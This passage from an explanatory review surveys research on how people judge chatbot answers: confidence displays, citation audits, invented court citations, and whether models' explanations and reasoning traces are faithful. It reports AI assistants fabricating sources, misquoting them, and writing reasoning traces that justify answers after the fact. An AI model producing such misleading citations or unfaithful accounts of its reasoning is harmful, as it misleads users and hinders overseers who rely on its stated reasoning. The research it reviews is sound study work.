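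Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its advice was wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers they received increased. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice are less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

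Participants who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Stated trust did predict reliance here, but participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have influenced their answers.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They did worse both with and without the chatbot, but there was no reliable evidence that the time limit made them less selective about its advice.

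The third experiment offered some participants 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. Without these measures, participants followed 87.6% of the right advice they consulted and 80.0% of the wrong advice. With them, participants were more selective, following 92.2% of the right advice and 57.7% of the wrong advice. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the false trust rate would fall from about 48% to about 38%.

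The experiment combined payment and feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. The same measures also raised accuracy without the chatbot from 42.4% to 64.2%, so they probably helped because participants worked out more of the puzzles themselves and had something to compare with the chatbot's answer. Participants still followed more than half of the wrong advice they consulted.

These results don't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use, because the researchers decided how often the chatbot was wrong. If people accept 80% of wrong answers and 93% of right ones, and half of all answers are wrong, they accept 40 wrong answers in every 100 they receive. If 5% are wrong, they accept 4, and their false trust rate is about 4%. Someone used to a chatbot that nearly always gets such puzzles right has good reason to follow it, and the researchers deliberately designed the experiment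 so that this habit would lead people to accept wrong answers.

Ordinary questions may be harder in another respect. Readers can test the answer of 10 cents by adding up the prices, since the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. But they can't work out an airline's refund rule by reasoning, so they may be less likely to notice when an answer gets it wrong. Outside a laboratory, though, people can search the web or ask someone, and they may have much more at stake than 20 cents. Real mistakes also vary more than the planted ones, and many will be less tempting. The experiments best show how people respond to a plausible error when they have only the answer and their own reasoning to go on.

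### Conversational tone

The way an answer is written can also affect whether people believe it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar compared a more conversational chatbot with a less conversational one. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, written for Pennsylvania State University. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list, received false information in reply and rated the chatbot's credibility. The false information seemed more credible coming from the more conversational version, even when it was as extreme as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

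The chatbot gave every participant false information, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational tone makes people less selective about what they believe. The tone might also make true answers more credible, even though it isn't evidence about cancer treatment. That would help people who are too suspicious of a good chatbot but harm those who receive a wrong answer.

Liao and Sundar also varied whether participants could check the answer. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to press a verification button before continuing, some could press it if they wished, and some had no such option. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, including nearly half of those who had a choice. Pressing it showed them whether evidence supported the answer, whereas the icon warned only that the information might be wrong. Among those who had a choice, however, some of the difference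 may be because the people who chose to check were more sceptical.

People don't always trust text more when a language model wrote it. In January 2024, researchers gave 199 people in the US three obscure general-knowledge questions, such as who wrote the *Codex Seraphinianus*. Half received advice written by ChatGPT, and half received a Google "featured snippet", a passage that Google's software selects from a web page. When the advice was wrong, the researchers put the same error into both versions. After the first question, trust averaged 5.04 out of 7 for ChatGPT's text and 4.99 for the snippets. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they followed the advice on any question.

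This result is compatible with Liao and Sundar's, because the two experiments tested different things. Participants in the general-knowledge experiment read prepared text, without having a conversation or knowing what kind of system had produced it. ChatGPT's writing style gave its short factual answers no clear advantage over text from a web page, but a friendly exchange or a well-known product name could still affect trust. Similar levels of trust also don't show that the trust was justified, since readers may have been too willing to believe both.

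### Hedges and displayed confidence

If confident wording makes readers trust an answer more, doubtful wording should make them trust it less. Whether this helps depends on which answers are worded doubtfully. Suppose readers reject half of the answers that contain a hedge (a phrase expressing uncertainty) and accept all the others. If all 100 answers in the earlier example contain a hedge, readers reject 10 of the 20 wrong answers but also 40 of the 80 right ones. They are more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If only 16 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones contain a hedge, readers reject 8 wrong answers and 4 right ones.

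*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarizes a study by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which people relied less on a language model when it was wrong if it said "I'm not sure, but...", while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Such wording makes people more selective only if it doesn't make them just as ready to reject right answers.

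Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed displays of uncertainty on 192 Americans with university degrees and no medical occupation. Each participant judged eight answers to difficult medical questions, four of them right and four wrong. They could follow links in the answer or search Google before deciding. A quarter of the participants saw no information about uncertainty, and the others saw one of three displays:

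- *Output-level*: a bar showing one uncertainty score for the whole answer.
- *Relation-level*: a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each.
- *Token-level*: red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
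| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| Output-level | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Relation-level | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Token-level | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

None of the displays made people significantly more or less selective, and none improved their accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%. People who saw the shaded words accepted more answers, both right and wrong, so shading added as a warning would have had the opposite of its intended effect.

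Participants who saw the diagram were less confident in their own final answers, averaging 3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for people who saw no uncertainty information. Yet they also checked less. They clicked links on 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The researchers suggest that the diagram let people assess reliability without leaving the page, but it did not make them more accurate.

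The poor results may be due as much to the uncertainty scores as to the displays. Models often give high confidence to wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately did not select answers whose scores were good. A display can't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones if the scores it shows don't differ between them. The three displays also used scores obtained in different ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of finer detail.

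When readers can't check every claim in a long answer, a display might do more good if it helped them decide what to check. Mei and colleagues built a tool that selects doubtful passages, ranks them, explains the concern about each and suggests what to do. In a small test with 18 people who had limited capacity for checking, the tool led to more efficient checking than ordinary confidence cues did.

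*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on confidence labels, with 5,151 American chatbot users. Each saw a screenshot of one question and answer about gardening, physics or medicine. One wrong answer said to water a snake plant every day, and another gave the starting dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol as 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some screenshots had no indicator, some showed icons for sources, and others expressed high or low confidence through a label, a percentage or the wording of the answer. The researchers assigned high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was right.

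Participants who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and wrong answers at 3.62. Answers marked as high confidence also averaged 3.77, and those marked as low confidence 3.62. The indicator therefore changed ratings by about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small. High confidence made people slightly more trusting and low confidence made them slightly more cautious, with no sign that the indicator's effect differed between right and wrong answers.

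Such labels could still help if they appeared mostly on the answers that warrant them. In the experiment, a misplaced label misled people about as strongly as a well-placed one helped them. Participants looked at a single screenshot and had nothing to gain or lose, so the labels might have a larger effect on someone making a real decision. Participants also rated medical answers as less accurate than the others whether or not they were, so here again they were more cautious but no better at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

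In a separate survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. Most also said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, especially about health (79%) and legal matters (77%). But the researchers' interviews with eight chatbot users suggest that people don't agree on what a confidence score means. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings during one interview. One interviewee thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so they wouldn't need to check it themselves.

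## Checking an answer against its sources

Users can find errors by checking an answer against its sources that they would miss by reading the answer alone. But checking is slow, and someone who checked every sentence a chatbot wrote would save little time by using one. Users therefore have to choose which answers to check and how thoroughly.

### When a check pays

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, and *c* the cost of checking. Someone who acts without checking expects to lose *p* × *L*. Someone who checks first pays *c* and still suffers the loss whenever the check misses the error, for an expected total of *c* + *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*). Checking is the better choice when

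*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Suppose a traveller is about to buy a ticket because a chatbot has said it is refundable, and will lose £400 if that is wrong. Calling the airline costs £5 in time and charges, and has an 80% chance of catching the error if there is one. If the chatbot has a 5% chance of being wrong, the call has an expected saving of 0.05 × £400 × 0.8 = £16, so it is worth making. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected saving is only £1.60, which is less than the call costs.

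Users seldom know *p* for the answer in front of them. An operator can estimate an average by testing a sample of answers, but that average covers both easy and obscure questions. The rule still gives users a threshold, because checking is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *c* ÷ (*L* × *d*). For the traveller that is 5 ÷ 320, or about one answer in 64. It is easier to judge whether a chatbot gets more than one refund question in 64 wrong than to estimate its error rate. If the ticket cost £4,000, the threshold would be one in 640, and few people could be confident that a chatbot was that reliable.

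The value of *d* depends on how the user checks the answer. A user who read the page the Air Canada chatbot linked to would have found the error, but one who only glanced at the web address would have been wrongly reassured. The rule also assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject a correct answer, but this can happen when the source is out of date.

### Checking one claim at a time

A traveller whose flight arrived five hours late asks an assistant whether Northway Air, an invented airline, owes any money. The assistant's short answer makes four claims and cites three sources, one of them twice.

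| Claim | Source cited | What the traveller finds |
|---|---|---|
| Northway pays £250 for delays of more than three hours | A page on Northway's website | The link is dead, and a search finds no such page |
| It pays in cash | A consumer guide | The guide says nothing about how Northway pays |
| It settles claims within two weeks | Northway's annual report | The report says this only of *undisputed* claims |
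| Passengers have six years to claim | The same consumer guide | The guide says six years, but Northway has since cut the limit to one |

To find these faults, the traveller has to check whether each source exists, contains the claim, supports the claim as worded, and is itself sound. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives real examples of all four faults. For this audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, journalists put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and examined the answers.

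The page cited for the £250 payment doesn't exist. In the audit, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all produced plausible links to pages that had never existed, some apparently on the broadcasters' own sites. A link can also be dead because a website has moved or deleted the page, so it is worth searching for the title before concluding that the source was invented. Biswas and Lin point out that a genuine source can also be hard to inspect. It may be behind a paywall, or the link may lead to a site's front page instead of the article.

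The source cited for the claim about cash is real but doesn't contain the claim. Similarly, Perplexity wrote that *Tagesschau*, a German news programme, had described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the article it cited contained no such description. A reader can quickly find the relevant passage by searching the page for a distinctive name or number. If the search finds nothing, the reader still has to skim the text, since the claim may be worded differently there.

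The two-week claim overstates its source because it drops the word "undisputed". A passenger could wait much longer if the airline disputes their case. Readers can easily miss this error when they check the source, because it contains nearly the same sentence. Quotations need equally careful checking. When the head of a British trade union said that its members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts", Perplexity changed the phrase to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. Perplexity also treated a lack of coverage as evidence. It found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not given one.

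The six-year limit matches its source exactly, but the source is out of date. Other sources were never reliable. Perplexity based part of an answer about Tesla's unpopularity on a satirical column without saying that it was satire. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech site that, according to Czech Radio, the army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. The reader has to check who wrote a source, when, and what interest the writer had in the matter. For a company's own rules, the best source is usually the current document that its staff apply.

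Even if all four claims had passed, the answer could still mislead by leaving something out. Suppose Northway pays nothing when bad weather causes the delay, and snow delayed this flight. The answer doesn't mention weather, so it has no citation about weather for the traveller to check. The traveller would have to read the rest of the airline's policy or search for the cases in which it refuses to pay. In the audit, when asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini based its answer on two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy page. It left out the two constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in office.

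Assistants also don't cite most of the pages they find. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages that its searches returned, Claude 19.9% and Grok 1.8%. Many of the uncited pages were probably irrelevant or repetitive, but a user who sees only the citations can't tell whether one of the other pages contained an exception to the answer.

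The traveller doesn't have to check everything. An error about whether Northway pays in two weeks or six would make little difference to the decision to apply. The deadline and the exceptions matter much more, and the traveller may be able to check both with one look at the airline's current policy.

### How often citations hold up

For the EBU and BBC audit, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of the assistants in May and June 2025, then judged 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Problems with sources were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

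The 45% can therefore include accurate answers that gave no sources, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average for sourcing problems would have been much lower, at about 18%.

The journalists told the assistants to use content from the journalists' own organisations where possible, which most users wouldn't do. This gave the assistants an extra way to fail, such as wrongly claiming that a broadcaster had not covered a story. The broadcasters also want regulators to hold AI companies to account, so they had some interest in finding faults, but they published many examples that readers can judge for themselves.

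These results are also old for a technology that changes so quickly. Among the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still quoting the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

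Newer audits look at individual citations and claims instead of whole answers. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined how three models cited sources when answering unsolved questions in biomedicine. Almost all the sources existed, but one model, GLM-5.1, invented some, mostly clinical trial registration numbers. Of the 4,649 real citations, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported it partly and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A reader who checked only that each source existed would have missed all of the roughly 740 wrong papers. A second AI judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%, so the exact number depends on the judge.

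Other audits report higher rates of support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes a test in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, cites a study by Xu and colleagues that found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 claims.

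The figures are closer than they look. If partial support counts as support, the *OpenBioRQ* models succeed 84% of the time, within the range for the commercial products. The audits cover different subjects and count different things, but in each of them between 6% and 22% of the citations or claims fail outright. The number of others that go somewhat further than their sources depends on how strictly the judge reads.

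These percentages can't simply replace *p* in the rule for checking, because they measure groundedness, not truth. *OpenBioRQ* found no detectable link between citing a wrong paper and how well the answer was otherwise grounded, though this doesn't rule one out. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* also cites two studies of source quality. In one, 71% to 86% of assistants' sources were credible, depending on the assistant and topic. In the other, a detector labelled as AI-generated about 16% of the cited pages it could read. Such detectors make mistakes, but a user who traces a claim to its source may sometimes find only another model's unsupported statement.

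### What citations do to trust

A citation can make an answer more convincing even if nobody opens it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Participants saw no citations, one or five, depending on their group. Of those who saw citations, some got links from a Google search for the answer's text, and others got links chosen at random from earlier participants' questions. The citations appeared as plain numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see its web address.

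Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one citation and five could be due to chance. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their evidence is weak. A difference of 0.13 could easily be chance, given the number of ratings and how widely they varied. They also treat the ten ratings from each person as if they came from ten different people, which makes all the differences look more certain than they are.

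Participants hovered over a citation on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.8%. On the other answers, they couldn't tell whether the links were relevant. Yet trust was 0.27 points lower with random links than with relevant ones. Trust averaged 7.55 on the answers where people hovered over a random link, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. It would have had to fall by nearly three points for people who noticed the irrelevant links to account for the whole difference. Much of the difference may be chance variation between the groups.

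The experiment recorded whether people hovered over a link, but not whether they opened the page. People trusted an answer less when they had hovered over its links, but they may have hovered because they already doubted the answer. People who hovered over a random link didn't trust the chatbot's later answers significantly less. Some may not have recognised from the address alone that the link was irrelevant. Those who did had good reason to doubt the chatbot's other citations, but the ratings show no sign that they did so.

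The number of citations can be just as misleading. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) collected 1,517 references from nine AI systems in July 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already an old model by then, gave exactly ten references every time they repeated a question, and they attribute this to a fixed setting. Ten references from such a system don't show that there is plenty of evidence.

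### Invented cases in court

In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted judicial decisions that an AI system had invented, as Biswas and Lin recount, and a federal court in New York sanctioned them in June 2023. The decisions looked real, with the names and references that lawyers expect. But the lawyers would have discovered their mistake at the first step of a claim-by-claim check, because they would not have found the decisions in a legal database.

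Checking a source can be worthwhile even when errors are rare, if a mistake would cost far more than the check. Suppose a lawyer would lose £5,000 by citing a court decision that the model invented, and that looking up a decision costs £10 and always shows whether it exists. Looking decisions up saves money on average if more than one in 500 is invented. The lawyer also has to read each decision, because a real one may not support the argument.

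Similar cases have followed in several countries. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, mention a child custody dispute in British Columbia in which the court ordered a lawyer to pay costs and audit all their files. In Ontario, a judge ordered a lawyer to show why they should not be held in contempt. The paper also cites a public database, kept by Damien Charlotin, that listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings worldwide on 14 May 2026. This total can't measure how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. It also excludes invented decisions that no court or opponent noticed.

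Courts treat these errors as a professional's failure to verify, not as an excusable fault in a tool. Lawyers have a duty to check the authorities they cite, and they have the training and databases to do it. A customer such as Moffatt has no such duty and usually does not know where the chatbot is likely to go wrong.

### What makes people check

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies to find out what makes people sceptical of an AI system's answer, what makes them verify it, and whether verifying it changes what they do. They focus mainly on advisers like Air Canada's chatbot, which an organisation provides to give information on its behalf. People usually consult these advisers to get something done, such as changing a booking, and may not be thinking about accuracy.

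Few of the studies tested advisers of this kind. Most of the evidence comes from search tools, quizzes and simulated advice, so it is unclear whether a company's name on a chatbot makes people check less. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but only six measured verification and two measured scepticism. When people in the other studies relied less on wrong answers, they may have checked the answers or become warier.

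General warnings did little. In one trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had no effect on whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, a warning about AI as a source made people trust it less in general without reducing the influence of particular false statements. An organisation can also undermine its own warning by advertising its chatbot as reliable while telling customers in the small print to check its answers.

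More specific information seems to work better. In a study of three kinds of task, people caught more errors when they had a description of where the AI system tended to fail. An airline could tell customers that its chatbot often confuses the rules for refunds before and after travel, which would help them estimate *p* for their question. No study in the review compared high-risk and low-risk subjects within one experiment, so we don't know whether people check more when they recognise a subject as risky.

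Sources and visible contradictions also reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources help because they make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on an AI system, although they still accepted some wrong answers.

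Operators can further reduce the cost of checking by showing the relevant passage beside the answer. If this cut the traveller's cost from £5 to 50p, checking would be worthwhile at an error rate as low as one in 640, instead of one in 64. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people engaged more with evidence that opened within the page than with links to other sites.

A design that makes an answer feel easier to check may not help people find errors. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films, about half of which was wrong, together with the source text. When colours marked how well each phrase matched the source, participants said the answer was easier to check and trusted the AI system more than when they saw plain text.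 The researchers didn't measure how many errors participants found, and greater trust is a doubtful benefit when so much of the answer was wrong.

Signs of uncertainty can help people choose which answers to check. In Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment, participants who saw a diagram of the arguments for and against an answer searched the web for 33.9% of the wrong answers and 15.7% of the right ones. With a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, the figures were 51.2% and 39.7%. Among participants who saw shaded words or no display, search rates for wrong and right answers didn't differ significantly. The better-aimed checks didn't improve accuracy. One possible reason is that people without medical training often couldn't settle a difficult question by searching, so *d* was low.

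An expression of doubt may also prompt people to open the source. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park found that participants checked the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% when it didn't. After checking, they accepted 58% of answers when the source matched and 16% when it was unrelated. Only six people took part, so these figures are only suggestive.

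In a larger experiment in Blanchard and colleagues' review, 400 people worked on logic and estimation problems. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left people to work out the final answer themselves. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally didn't make people better at choosing when to rely on the advice. In some groups, people became more confident after choosing badly.

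## Asking the model to explain, rate or repeat its answer

Asking the model about its own answer is quicker than checking a source, and people can do it even when the answer comes without one. They ask why the model gave that answer, how sure it is, and what it is able to do. The model produces its reply by predicting text, just as it produced the answer, so the reply can also be wrong. The reply is evidence of whether the answer is right only if the model tends to reply differently when the answer is wrong.

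### What an explanation can show

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot why a ticket is refundable, and it replies that the ticket is a flexible fare and that the airline refunds all flexible fares. The traveller can check this argument by looking up the fare type and the airline's rule. The reply also appears to describe how the chatbot arrived at its answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes that process accurately.

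An argument can be sound even if the model produced the answer in some other way, and a faithful report of how the model produced it can describe a bad method. If the chatbot had really taken the rule from another airline's website, a faithful report would include this, and the traveller would know not to rely on the answer. Chatbots usually explain why an answer is right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" in this sense, without assuming that it describes how the model reached the answer.

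### Whether reasoning traces are faithful

Training may do little to make a reasoning trace accurate, even though the trace looks like better evidence than an explanation written afterwards because the model predicts its answer from it. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training rewarded correct answers and proper formatting, but did not directly reward the content of the trace. Such training favours traces that help produce right answers, whether or not they are valid derivations.

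In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% in one model but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched on. The paper gives preliminary evidence that the models leaned towards yes or no and produced arguments afterwards to justify that answer. The test can only detect unfaithful reasoning that leads to a contradiction, so the low rates don't show that these models' reasoning traces are otherwise faithful.

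A trace may also continue after the answer is settled. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions, and used three methods to find the model's answer partway through a trace:

- They trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity.
- They cut the trace short and made the model answer immediately.
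- They gave the partial trace to another model and asked whether the text had indicated an answer yet.

On questions that mainly required recall, the first two methods could often identify the final answer near the start, well before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at more similar rates. On a measure of how far the text and the internal activity diverged in pace, where 0 means they advanced together, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions, and GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227. A long trace on an easy question is therefore poor evidence of careful work, but it isn't a sign of error either. Passages where the model backtracked or announced a sudden realisation were more informative, because they occurred almost only in responses where the probe showed large changes. *Beyond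 the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also reports that once a model has committed to an answer, later steps have little effect on that answer.

Even when a trace affects the answer, readers may not be able to tell which parts of it matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small models 50 times from each step of their solutions to maths problems, to measure how much that step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In two steps of one geometry solution, the model wrote that there might be an error. One of these steps made no difference, while the other raised the chance of reaching the same answer from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that tried to pick out the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but much worse than was achievable. Special training helped considerably with traces that ended in wrong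 answers, but much less with those that ended in right ones.

People do badly on a similar task. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 university graduates traces for simple arithmetic problems. Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if it were removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one trace, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Removing the sentence that gave the distance made no difference, probably because the model could still read the distance in the question. The experiment shows that people can't easily predict how a trace unfolds, but not that they would misjudge which facts the final answer depends on.

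Explanations can still help predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. If *a* is their accuracy without the explanation and *b* their accuracy with it, the score is

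(*b* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, and the score is 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information that an outsider doesn't have. But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors.

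People can predict a model's answer without knowing whether the answer is right. A model could accurately explain that it gave most weight to a patient's age and still make the wrong diagnosis. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that explanations, like answers, can vary between identical requests, and that asking for an explanation can itself make the answer less accurate.

### Whether explanations help people judge answers

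An unfaithful explanation would still be useful if it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues tested this with high-school graduates, 25 in each of five groups. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics or chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with DeepSeek R1's answers, four right and four wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, plus $3 for taking part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

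| Shown with the answer | Answers judged correct | False trust rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Supporting argument | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |

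People accepted more answers when they saw a supporting argument. The false trust rate was lowest when they saw arguments both for and against the answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and supporting arguments persuade people, but only arguments both for and against help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The difference is less clear in their figures. The supporting argument also lowered the false trust rate slightly, because it raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 3.8. With the full trace, people accepted right answers 21.0 points more often than wrong ones, almost the same as with arguments for and against (20.8). On problems that participants said they could not solve, the full trace had the lowest false trust rate, at 43.9%, compared with 45.9% with arguments for and against and 54.3% with the answer alone.

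The differences are also small for the size of the sample. The false trust rate fell from 47.3% to 40.9%, which means that about 52 of 110 accepted answers were wrong in one group and 45 of 110 in the other. This difference of seven could easily be due to chance, as could the rise in answers judged correct from 57.3% to 66.0%. The main text reports no significance tests. The experiment therefore can't show that one kind of explanation is better than another, and is only weak evidence that any of them is better than none.

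The study does show that people can feel they understand how an AI system reached its answer without having learned how it did. Participants said that the supporting argument helped them understand this in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full trace. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the supporting arguments from the question and the answer alone, so they weren't a record of how DeepSeek R1 reached its answer.

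Users can easily ask a chatbot for the case against its answer, but it will probably produce one even when the answer is right. In an example from the researchers, the answer to a calculus problem was correct, but the case against it listed mistakes that someone might have made, such as getting −1 for a quantity that equals 1. Readers who can't do the calculation themselves may take this for a real objection.

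Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

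When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The rest of the table fits the pattern that Blanchard and colleagues describe. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources made them more selective. Explanations also discouraged further questions. When the answer was right and had no sources, 71.4% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, compared with 28.2% if there was one.

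A contradiction in an explanation can also reveal an error. Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to this gap. Checking whether an explanation's details agree with its conclusion is still worthwhile, although a consistent explanation can also be wrong.

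People may notice a poor explanation more easily when they have another to compare it with. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI assistant's help. Some of its suggestions came with justifications, and the researchers had told the model to make some of these false. When participants rated each response separately, their trust did not differ significantly between the types of response. When they ranked responses side by side, they preferred those with justifications and placed false justifications lower. Headlines have no single right answer, so the study doesn't show that comparison helps people find factual errors. Chatbots also usually show one response at a time, as in the separate ratings, where false justifications didn't significantly lower trust.

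### Asking how sure the model is

A model's statement that it is "90% sure" is useful only if the confidence it states tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The figure can be read as a probability only if, in addition, about 90% of the answers it gives with that confidence to that kind of question are right. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested both properties by giving DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions. They dropped one question because its answer was disputed.

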